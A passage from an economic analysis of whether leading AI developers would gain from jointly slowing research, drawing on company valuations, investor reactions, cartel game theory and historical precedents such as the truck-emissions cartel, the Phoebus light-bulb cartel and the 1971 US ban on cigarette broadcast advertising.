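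A slowdown might also change the size of later profits. A 12 per cent increase in every later year's profit would compensate shareholders for a one-year delay. In the four-developer research example, the best agreement more than doubled joint profit, which would make up for a delay of about seven years. But that gain would require the developers to keep research spending lower permanently and no outsider to take their customers. A one-year pause followed by a return to full speed would save money only once and would delay all later profits.

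### What investors are paying for

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was $2.5 billion, an annual rate of $10 billion. At a 12 per cent discount rate, that profit continued forever would be worth $83 billion, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's valuation on the smaller share count. The rest of the valuation depends on growth. If Anthropic earned nothing for five years and its profit then grew by 4 per cent a year, it would have to earn about $207 billion in the sixth year to justify the valuation.

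Anthropic's value rose fast before it went public. In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. By August, six of its backers expected it to go public at $2 trillion, or 43 times its last disclosed annual sales, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). The November offering valued it at less than that, though the price of $83 a share was above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first suggested. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, and sold more in a private placement (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering had passed the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June even before the banks took up their option on extra shares.

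SpaceX is close to a merger with Tesla, and OpenAI may go public as soon as 2027.

Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market. The figure comes from an August Wall Street Journal report on what Anthropic would probably tell investors. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, compares it with the $28.5 trillion that SpaceX claimed. Both figures estimate a total addressable market, which is all the spending a company could conceivably compete for, not the revenue it expects. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualised, is about 0.2 per cent of $30 trillion. If it kept 30 per cent of revenue as profit, it would need about 2.3 per cent of that market to earn the $207 billion.

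Anthropic's October prospectus is more directly relevant to a slowdown. Mowshowitz read it as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Five weeks later, Amodei asked for a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so it would remove that danger. But investors who had paid for the growth that self-improvement might bring would have to expect less growth.

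Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent when news of its slower revenue growth in the third quarter first came out, according to Mowshowitz. He thought the fall would have been larger if traders had not already known that the quarter was weak.

### How investors reacted to the announcements

The chief executives' September exchange took place on a Saturday, when markets were closed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, so later fundraising is a better guide than share prices to what their investors thought.

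OpenAI's fundraising went badly. Around September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). By the end of October it had cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had secured about $11 billion (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026)). The round was still open in December. Investors reportedly worried about OpenAI's valuation and its ability to raise cash, and the lower target followed a week of doubts about whether spending on data centres and chips would earn an adequate return. Investors who doubt those returns might welcome lower spending. But Anthropic's chief executive had started the September exchange, and Anthropic raised a record sum two months later, so public support for pacing evidently did not stop a developer from raising money.

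Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on 30 November, the day the company announced its training delay. They had opened about 7 per cent higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

It would be wrong to conclude that investors liked the delay. There was a lot of other news:

- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and investors expected a cybersecurity announcement.
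- The investment firm Wedbush had begun covering the stock with a target of $120, according to EconoTimes' *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target* (2026). Baird, another firm, began covering it the same week and recommended buying.
- The shares were already climbing. They had risen 11 per cent in the previous session, before anyone outside the company knew of the delay (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)).

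The likely effect of the delay was also too small to detect in the share price. Postponing all of Anthropic's profits by six weeks would cut its value by about 1.3 per cent, or $1.20 a share, and the shares rose by more than $14 that day. The rise makes it unlikely that investors expected a very large loss. If they had thought the delay would cost a tenth of the company's value, the day's other news would have had to raise the share price by 29 per cent to produce that gain.

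Other companies' share prices can help show what kind of slowdown, if any, investors expected. Suppliers sell less in any slowdown that cuts spending, but rival developers gain if Anthropic slows down alone.

| What investors expect | Anthropic | Other developers | Chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic slows alone and loses ground | Falls | Rise | Little change |
| All slow and joint profit rises | Rises | Rise | Fall |
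| All slow and joint profit falls | Falls | Fall | Fall |
| Actual change on 30 November | +15.9% | Alphabet +7.4%, SpaceX over +3% | Nvidia +1.4%, chip index +2.7% |

The day's prices do not fit any of the three cases. Chip makers roughly matched or beat the Nasdaq index, which rose 1.5 per cent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) attributes Alphabet's rise to an investment bank's praise for Google's newest Gemini model. SpaceX rose on the merger news, and the chip index was recovering from a monthly loss of 11.7 per cent, according to TMTPost's *美股收评* (2026). The simplest reading is that investors did not expect a long industry-wide slowdown, so their reaction shows little about how they would value one.

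Analysts' comments are more informative than the share price. Ygal Arounian of Wedbush did not expect "material impacts" on Anthropic's revenue, because investors already allowed for short delays, but thought this could change if the delays grew longer. Baird's Rob Oliver recommended Anthropic's stock partly because customers adopt its new models so quickly, a reason that would no longer apply in a long slowdown.

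### Investors who own several developers

An investor who owns shares in only one developer gains when it takes customers from the others, but an investor with equal stakes in all of them does not, and would prefer them all to spend less on research. Some economists argue that such common ownership weakens competition even without an agreement between firms, because managers consider what their largest shareholders want.

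If each firm in the four-developer example counts 50 cents of every dollar it takes from its rivals as a loss, total research spending falls from $30.6 billion to $18.9 billion and joint profit rises from $4.4 billion to $8.6 billion, without any agreement among the firms. If each firm counts only 10 cents, research spending falls to $28.1 billion and joint profit rises to $5.4 billion.

The best-known evidence comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared fares on American routes as the airlines' shareholders changed. They estimated that common ownership made fares 3 to 7 per cent higher on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They traced the link with fares to the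 part of the earlier study's ownership measure that changes with the airlines' market shares. The result also depended on how much control the earlier study assigned to the shareholders of bankrupt airlines. It is therefore unsettled whether common owners affect prices at all, and neither study measured their effect on research budgets.

One AI developer, Google, owns part of another, Anthropic. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) lists Google among the offering's cornerstone investors, who commit to buy shares in advance. If Google owned 10 per cent of Anthropic, it would lose 10 cents through its stake for every dollar of profit it took from Anthropic. That gives Google a slight reason to compete less hard, but it gives Anthropic none. Google may also have little say in what Anthropic does, because Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly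 hold non-voting stock.

### Suppliers and lenders

Nvidia and TSMC, which design and make AI chips, were cornerstone investors too. In a slowdown, they would receive a small part of whatever Anthropic saved because they own shares in it, but they would also lose sales as its suppliers.

The same conflict affects anyone who invests in the whole market. In the four-developer example, the best agreement cuts research spending by $20.6 billion and raises the developers' profit by $5.6 billion. If suppliers had kept half of that spending as profit, they would lose $10.3 billion. An investor with equal stakes in the developers and their suppliers loses from the agreement whenever suppliers keep more than 27 cents of each research dollar as profit. Axios reported in the summer that about 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to AI, and that a record third of American wealth was in those shares.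 Large funds that own small stakes in every developer also own chip makers, cloud companies and data-centre builders, so common ownership may well lead them to oppose a slowdown.

Such fears may already affect suppliers' share prices. AI-linked shares fell sharply at the end of October, in a week when several large technology companies reported or forecast less capital spending than analysts had expected. Investors also doubted the returns on that spending, so it is hard to say which worry caused the fall.

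Lenders have different interests from shareholders. A bank that finances a data centre receives the same interest whether the data centre's tenant doubles its sales or grows them tenfold, but it can lose the loan if the tenant stops paying. A short slowdown that reduced a developer's losses might reassure lenders, but a long one would worry them, because companies that borrowed to build computing capacity for the developer are counting on its growth to repay their debt.

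### Less new capital and fewer accidents

A developer that spends less has to raise less money, so it can sell fewer new shares. The benefit to existing shareholders is small. If OpenAI raised $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the new investors would own 1.6 per cent of the company. Avoiding that dilution is worth far less than a year's profit growth.

The savings from a slowdown matter more to a developer that might not be able to raise more money. At the third-quarter rate, $20 billion would cover OpenAI's adjusted operating losses for about five and a half months. Cutting research compute by a quarter would stretch that to about six and a half months, provided OpenAI could stop paying for the compute and lost no sales. If investors had already forced a developer to cut back, an agreed slowdown could help it because its rivals would be cutting too. Anthropic would gain little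 in this way because it has so much cash.

Shareholders also have an interest in avoiding disasters. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without insurance, much of the cost would fall on the developers and their shareholders.

Suppose a catastrophe would leave the company's shares worthless. At a 12 per cent discount rate, a year's delay would raise their value only if it increased the company's chance of survival by more than 12 per cent of its old level. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. If the risk is 25 per cent, the delay would have to reduce it to below 16 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, shareholders would lose slightly even if the delay removed it entirely, because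 a 90 per cent chance of profit now is worth a little more than certain profit a year later.

That calculation covers only the value of the shares. Shareholders presumably also want to survive, and a fund that owns shares across the whole market would lose money if an accident damaged other companies. But an investor who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely has little financial reason to back a long delay.

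### Can investors insist on growth?

Anthropic's shareholders have unusually little power over it. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors could defend a costly slowdown as part of their duty to balance these interests.

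Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes how votes are divided. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. On most other matters put to shareholders, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single share that carries no right to profits. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stayed, and that they and the employees together could overrule the trust. Investors could not use their votes to block a slowdown or to impose a longer one.

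Investors could still sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the offering that the company's public purpose might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. A lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and to pay employees in shares. It would also reduce the value of any ordinary shares the founders own.

A developer that has to keep raising money is more exposed to pressure from investors. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation, which Axios considered less significant than Anthropic's legal form. But because OpenAI is losing more than $10 billion a quarter, investors can put pressure on it without votes, by declining to join the next funding round. When OpenAI set a deadline for commitments in October, some investors reduced the amounts they had planned to invest.

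## Would the profit hold the agreement together?

Even if slowing down raised the developers' joint profit, each could earn more by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. In the four-developer research example, a complying member spends $2.5 billion a year on research and earns a profit of $2.5 billion. If one member secretly raises its research spending to $11.8 billion, its share of industry revenue rises from 25 to 61 per cent and its profit to $5.2 billion.

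| Profit per firm | Output example | Research example ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 324 | 1.1 |
| Agreement | 506 | 2.5 |
| Defector | 791 | 5.2 |
| Each other firm | 316 | 1.1 |

A firm that cheats on the output agreement raises its profit by 56 per cent, while one that cheats on the research agreement more than doubles its profit. The research agreement requires firms to cut research by two thirds, whereas the output agreement requires them to cut output by three eighths, so a firm that breaks the research agreement has more room to expand.

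If the others respond by returning to competition for good, the defector earns $1.4 billion less in every later year than it would have under the agreement. After two years, these losses cancel its $2.7 billion gain, about as quickly as in the output example. At a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, the threat of competition would deter cheating even if the others took three years to notice it.

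A profitable slowdown would be fairly easy to sustain on those figures. But they assume that when competition resumes, all four developers start level.

### A lead that outlasts the cheating

A developer that cheats by doing more research than agreed ends up with a better model and, if AI does much of the research, a faster way to build the next one. A lysine producer that sold more than agreed in one year didn't have a better product the next year, and its rivals could win back their customers by matching its price.

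Anthropic's June essay gives some idea of how fast this is changing. The company tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

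Suppose a defector's models improve by 10 per cent a month while the others' improve by 5 per cent, and that better models make research proportionally more productive. After two months, each dollar the defector spends on research achieves about 10 per cent more than a rival's dollar. If the others then find out and all four developers' models improve by 10 per cent a month, the defector keeps that advantage. It would earn about $2.5 billion a year in open competition, as much as the agreement paid it, while each rival would earn $0.8 billion. The threat of open competition, which could deter cheating for three years in the first calculation, therefore no longer deters it after two months.

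That result depends on the leader's advances never leaking to rivals. Followers usually match a released model within months, and if the defector's advantage faded that quickly, the threat of competition would again do much to deter defection. But a defector could keep its best model inside the company, where it would speed up research without giving rivals anything to copy. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between development and deployment to their two-firm model, during which a new capability stays hidden and earns nothing. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes an agreed slowdown harder to sustain.

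Secret research is also harder to notice than extra sales. Stigler's sellers could suspect a cheat when they lost customers, but a developer loses no customers to a rival's experiment until the rival releases a product. As Favaro and Clark warned, a developer can easily hide a training run, and the chips and other inputs have many innocent uses.

Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels monitor their members closely, for example through regular reports or a joint sales agency, so they seldom need costly punishments. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could provide similar monitoring, because they would examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them. He called them the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

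Monitoring would not repair the damage once a developer had cheated. In the lysine cartel, a producer that sold more than its quota had to buy from those that had sold less than theirs. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to make a defector share its new model with the other developers, which would remove its lead but give more developers a possibly dangerous model.

### How long cartels last

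Real cartels can survive a lot of cheating. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7, and just under a tenth ended within two years. Antitrust authorities ended almost 80 per cent of them. About a sixth broke up before the authorities intervened, because members cheated or producers outside the cartel grew, and cheating was the main cause for only six cartels. An aluminium phosphide cartel, for instance, collapsed after eleven months because one producer was charging far less than the agreed price. In many of the other cartels, members cheated occasionally and the agreement continued.

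The average duration is probably too high, because the authorities may never notice a cartel that collapses within months. But cartels that nobody caught may have lasted longer than those in the sample. The study also counts a cartel as active as long as its members keep trying to collude, even if they no longer affect the price much.

The convictions also do not mean that profit was unimportant. Since the 1990s, the first member to confess has often been able to escape punishment, so a firm that no longer gains from a cartel can leave by reporting it. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamin cartel, confessed to fixing the price of methionine, another animal-feed ingredient. That cartel had little effect by then because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, a chemical for which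 two firms controlled the whole world market.

Members' patience also affects how long a cartel lasts. *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of more than 500 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. The study of 81 cartels found no such effect from market interest rates, but it did find that firms close to bankruptcy, which may close before a price war could hurt them, were too impatient to keep colluding.

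None of the leading developers is in that position, but OpenAI is closest to it because of its losses and its trouble raising money. These problems might tempt it to cheat to win customers quickly. But OpenAI would also save more than Anthropic by cutting research, so it is hard to say whether its losses make it a less reliable member.

All 81 cartels fixed prices or divided markets. They lasted a long time, which shows that firms can cope with cheating when its effects are temporary. This gives little reason to expect an agreement to slow AI development to survive cheating if a research lead is permanent.

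### Restraint without extra profit

The calculations so far assume that developers want only profit. A developer that fears where the race is heading may prefer that everyone hold back, even if it could win by racing alone. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each party will hold back if it is confident that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing even if it is confident that the others will hold back.

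The difference depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose two developers are level, and winning is worth 1 and losing 0. If either races, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both and leaves no winner. Otherwise, a developer that races alone wins, and if both move at the same pace, each has an even chance. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used the same risk in a fuller model of two rival states.

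| Expected payoff to one developer | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the other holds back | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| It holds back, the other races | −0.15 | −0.75 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 1, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 5, neither wants to race while the other holds back, but each would still race if it expected the other to race. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 52 per cent likely to do the same.

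The problem changes from one kind to the other when the harm from a catastrophe is about 2.3 times the value of winning. If the loser still got 30 per cent of the prize, the threshold would be 1.3 times. That may be closer to the developers' situation, because a company with the second-best model can still sell it. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. They also found that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are nearly level, as the leading American developers are.

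Even a developer that cares only about its own profit may slow down for fear of a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms seek only profit, racing and pacing are both equilibria if the risk of disaster is moderate, and only pacing is if the risk is high. When the firms pace, one that gets too far ahead of safety research voluntarily stops until safety research or its rival catches up. A defector with the same fear would not push its lead as far as it could.

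The fear has to outweigh what the firms give up. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose unsafe development can expect 68 points each if nothing goes wrong, compared with 59 each for two who always play safe. Playing safe together gives the higher expected score only if the unsafe players face more than a 13 per cent chance of losing everything.

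### Anthropic's offer and its delay

Some of what the developers have said fits an assurance problem. Altman told reporters in the summer that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did so. A company that preferred joint restraint to winning would make that offer, but a company that planned to cheat could make it too, and the offer did not yet bind Anthropic.

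Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had withdrawn an internal promise to halt development if conditions became dangerous. The company attributed the change to a political climate that put national competitiveness ahead of caution. A developer that wants joint restraint might drop such a promise once it stops expecting others to hold back, but so might one that only wants profit.

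The training delay that Anthropic adopted alone in November is better evidence. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he also said he could extend the delay if safety and security work fell short by January.

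The AI Futures Project's model suggests a much smaller sacrifice. Lifland reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. If Anthropic's profits were delayed by the same two or three days, its shareholders would lose about $1 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of the company's value.

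Outsiders also cannot easily tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

The 14-day wait before using a new model in research would do more, because it would make a lead compound more slowly. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to the wait for as long as AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Rivals would learn more about Anthropic's intentions from a wait it kept up when waiting hurt the company than from a single six-week delay.

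In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei could not simply agree to pause, since all four say AI is a grave danger. All four had publicly backed pacing by September, but they had not agreed on any limits by December. The law may explain part of this, and they would also need China's cooperation. They may also disagree about the danger. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and a developer who thinks so has less reason to give up a lead.

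### How much profit would have to add

In the example where a catastrophe costs 1, racing alone is worth 0.2 more than holding back together. To prevent defection, a cheat must stand to lose later profit worth at least that much. If winning is worth only what Anthropic is worth today, about $1.5 trillion, 0.2 of that is about $300 billion.

The savings on research are far smaller than that. Even if Anthropic cut research compute by a quarter forever and lost no sales, the saving of $4.5 billion a year would be worth about $38 billion today at a discount rate of 12 per cent. A permanent agreement that doubled profits, as in the research example, would be worth much more, but the companies' accounts show little sign of gains on that scale.

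A saving of $38 billion would only slightly lower the point at which the developers prefer joint restraint, from a catastrophe whose harm is 2.3 times the value of winning to one whose harm is 2.2 times that value. If they think the danger is smaller than that, the saving is too small to stop them from defecting. If they think it is greater, they would rather hold back together even without the saving, provided each trusts the others to do the same.

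## What happened when other industries agreed to hold back technology or rivalry?

Carmakers have held back together on technology, light-bulb makers on quality, and cigarette companies on advertising. These cases give some idea of where the extra profit came from and how long it lasted, although in several of them nobody measured the profit.

### Cleaner exhausts

In January 1969 the US government sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, installing and buying patents on equipment to control air pollution from cars, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The government had encouraged the companies to work together on this equipment. It now accused them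 of using that cooperation to delay the equipment, starting as early as 1953, according to Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

The carmakers had a clear motive for delay. Equipment that cleans a car's exhaust adds to the price of the car, but most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. A carmaker that fitted it early would have gained few customers. The carmaker would also have shown regulators that the equipment worked, and they could then have required it on every car.

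Companies outside the industry weakened the carmakers' position. According to James Krier and Edmund Ursin's *Pollution and Policy* (1977), California had decided to require exhaust devices on new cars once it had approved at least two. In 1964 it approved four, all from independent manufacturers. The carmakers had said they could not be ready before the 1967 model year, but they then fitted their own equipment to 1966 models.

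A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the carmakers settled in October 1969 without admitting liability. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information on emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). Others then sued for damages in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, but conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, so it is unknown how much time the carmakers gained or how much money they saved.

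From June 2009 to October 2014, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks in their diesel cars and the distance a car could travel between AdBlue refills, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). The cars inject AdBlue, a liquid that breaks down nitrogen oxides, into their exhaust, and a larger tank lets them use more of it between refills. Margrethe Vestager, the European Union's competition commissioner, said the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing on it (EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021)).

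According to Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case*, this was the first time the Commission had punished an agreement on technical development. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Smaller tanks presumably saved money and space, but the Commission's letter doesn't estimate how much. The Commission saw no reason to pursue the companies over their shared minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company could still exceed them.

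### Late technology at a higher price

Europe's truck makers offer the best evidence on profit. MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF, which made about nine in ten of Europe's medium and heavy trucks, colluded from 1997 to 2011. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines truck producers € 2.93 billion for participating in a cartel* (2016), they coordinated list prices, the timing of cleaner engines and how they passed the cost on to customers, but they were not trying to evade the emission standards.

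In April 1998, the truck makers agreed not to promote trucks that met the next emissions standard, Euro 3, before the law required them, according to the British Competition Appeal Tribunal's damages judgment in *Royal Mail Group Limited v DAF Trucks Limited* (2023). They also agreed to charge an extra 4,500 to 5,000 guilders (about €2,000 to €2,300) for the new technology on heavy trucks. They later agreed not to sell Euro 4 trucks before September 2004, two years before that standard applied.

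The tribunal saw no obvious reason why the late introduction of cleaner trucks would have cost the two customers that had sued, Royal Mail and BT, any money. Those trucks were more expensive to buy and sometimes to run, and British customers didn't want to pay for them. The tribunal suggested that agreeing on introduction dates mattered mainly because it helped the truck makers agree on price increases.

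DAF's profit margin rose with each new standard for which the tribunal had data. DAF's expert attributed this to other improvements introduced at the same time, such as more efficient engines, but the tribunal attributed it to the cartel. The claimants' expert put the extra margin on cleaner trucks at only £1.4 million for Royal Mail, out of an alleged total overcharge of about £30 million. On those figures, more than 95 per cent of the overcharge came from ordinary price-fixing.

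The tribunal put the overcharge at 5 per cent, about half what the claimants had sought. That came to about £15 million on their purchases of roughly £306 million.

The companies may have kept much of their gain despite the fine. *Truckmakers may still gain from cartel*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, puts typical sales at 350,000 trucks a year, which makes the fine about €600 for each truck sold over the 14 years. If the 5 per cent overcharge applied across Europe, the cartel earned more than €600 extra on any truck that cost over €12,000. Damages could still change this result, since customers had brought well over a thousand claims by the time of the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Royal Mail Group Limited v DAF Trucks Limited & Others* (2020).

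MAN ended the cartel by reporting it in September 2010. The Commission raided the other companies the following January.

### The thousand-hour light bulb

At the end of 1924 the world's main light-bulb makers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, formed a cartel called Phoebus. It divided up markets and set a standard life of 1,000 hours for household bulbs. *The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* (Krajewski, 2014) describes how members sent samples to a Swiss laboratory and paid fines if their bulbs lasted too long. The average life fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in 1933–34.

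Krajewski reports that members' sales rose by a quarter in the four years after 1926–27. Customers had to replace the shorter-lived bulbs sooner, but more homes were also getting electricity, and Phoebus restrained competition in other ways. We therefore cannot tell how much profit came from the 1,000-hour limit. Small Japanese producers outside the cartel undercut its prices, and the Second World War ended the agreement.

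People disagree about whether the limit harmed customers. A filament that runs cooler lasts longer but gives less light for the same electricity. In its 1951 *Report on the Supply of Electric Lamps*, Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission called any standard life a compromise and rejected the charge that Phoebus had shortened bulb life to sell more bulbs.

A rough calculation supports the choice of 1,000 hours. A bulb designed to last 2,000 hours needs about 10 per cent more electricity to give the same light. Over 1,000 hours, it would use 6 kilowatt-hours more than a 60-watt bulb designed to last that long, and would save the customer half the price of a bulb. It would be worth buying only if a bulb cost more than 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity. That was about 60 cents at the 5 cents a kilowatt-hour that American households roughly paid in the 1930s, and a bulb cost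 much less.

But this does not explain the fines. Customers with cheap electricity or hard-to-reach lamps might have preferred longer-lasting bulbs, which the fines discouraged members from offering. The limit could have suited most customers and still raised the cartel's profits.

Phoebus could sell more light bulbs by making each one burn out sooner, whereas AI developers that slowed down would save money by keeping each model on sale for longer.

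### Cigarettes off the air

In 1970 the US Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, starting on 2 January 1971. The ban is the closest precedent for a government restraint meant to protect public safety that may also raise an industry's profits.

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, speaking for the Tobacco Institute, told the Senate that cigarette companies could voluntarily end broadcast advertising by September 1970. They wanted an exemption from antitrust law in order to do so, according to Doron (1979), in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*.

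Six companies sold over 99 per cent of American cigarettes, and they competed mainly through advertising. A Philip Morris executive said that television advertising was meant to make smokers switch brands, not to create new smokers. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) supports this, finding that advertising had no significant effect on total demand but did stimulate competition before the ban. This matches the case in the research example where extra spending adds almost nothing to industry revenue, so a joint cut raises profit the most.

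In 1968 the brokerage Smith, Barney and Company told investors that, by its estimate, a ban would have raised that year's earnings per share by roughly 25 per cent at R. J. Reynolds and by over 60 per cent at two smaller companies.

Cigarette advertising spending was $80 million lower in 1971 than in 1970. Americans smoked about 27 billion packs a year, so the saving was about 0.3 cents a pack. Doron estimated the industry's profit at around 1.5 cents a pack, so the saving was about a fifth of profit.

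The studies disagree about how long the saving lasted. Doron wrote that spending remained well below its 1964–71 average for the next five years. Qi, in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, used company records that lawsuits later made public and found that spending passed its pre-ban level within five years. The published version of the paper attributes 74 per cent of the rise after the ban to how competition between the companies developed over time, and 26 per cent to learning. Qi's evidence is more detailed, so the saving was probably temporary.

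Companies also competed in other ways, moving money from advertising into promotions. Federal Trade Commission figures show that advertising fell from 82 per cent of the industry's marketing spending in 1970 to 21 per cent in 1990.

Cigarette sales grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year in the five years after the ban. Doron contrasts this with a fall of 1.6 per cent a year in consumption per person between 1964 and 1970, but the comparison exaggerates the change because total sales also grow with the population. The ban also ended broadcasters' obligation to balance cigarette commercials with free anti-smoking ones, which had been worth about $50 million of airtime a year. Schneider, Klein and Murphy (1981) also concluded that the ban increased smoking, in *Governmental Regulation of Cigarette Health Information*. Baltagi and Levin (1986) disagreed in *Estimating Dynamic Demand for Cigarettes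 Using Panel Data*.

Evidence on profits is mixed as well:

- Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the ban reduced competition and raised profits.
- Mitchell and Mulherin (1988), in *Finessing the Political System*, reached a similar conclusion from share prices.
- Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, also used share prices and found no evidence of a gain.
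- Wooster and Gallet (2005) estimated that anti-smoking policies between 1964 and 1971 cost the industry about $1.5 billion, but this covers many measures besides the ban.

Share-price studies have to identify the day investors learned something new, which is difficult here because investors had been discussing a ban since at least 1968 and the industry had offered to stop advertising in 1969. The ban probably raised profits for a few years, but the evidence for a lasting gain is weak.

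The ban may also have protected the six companies from new competitors, which would have found it hard to launch a brand without television advertising. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers stuck to their usual brands more after the ban. But they became more sensitive to price, which would have made it harder for the companies to raise prices.

In the early 1950s, some cigarette companies advertised their products as less harmful than others. According to *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (Regulation, 1986), these advertisements helped smaller companies win customers and led to rapid improvements in cigarette design, but hurt the industry as a whole. The Federal Trade Commission then restricted such claims. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* found that cigarette companies' shares recovered after the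 advertisements stopped. Limiting this kind of competition seems to have helped shareholders while removing a reason to make cigarettes less dangerous.

### Fixing prices while competing in other ways

The cigarette companies moved their spending after a law closed off one form of competition. Firms that fix prices can also move their spending to other forms of competition, and may end up worse off than if they had never colluded. Economists use the term semicollusion for firms that collude on some decisions and compete on others. Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion*, considered firms that choose their research or capacity separately and then share the market as a cartel. If firms that invest more get a larger share, each has a reason to invest too much.

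Suppose the four firms in the output example pay 10 for each unit of capacity and can then produce at no further cost. They agree to sell the most profitable quantity and divide sales in proportion to capacity. Once they have built their plants, they earn the most by selling 50 units at a price of 50, for a total of 2,500. But each firm keeps building to increase its share of that revenue, until another unit of capacity would add only 10 to its revenue.

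| | Capacity | Units sold | Price | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | 72 | 72 | 28 | 1,296 |
| Agreement on sales only | 187.5 | 50 | 50 | 625 |
| Agreement on sales and capacity | 45 | 45 | 55 | 2,025 |

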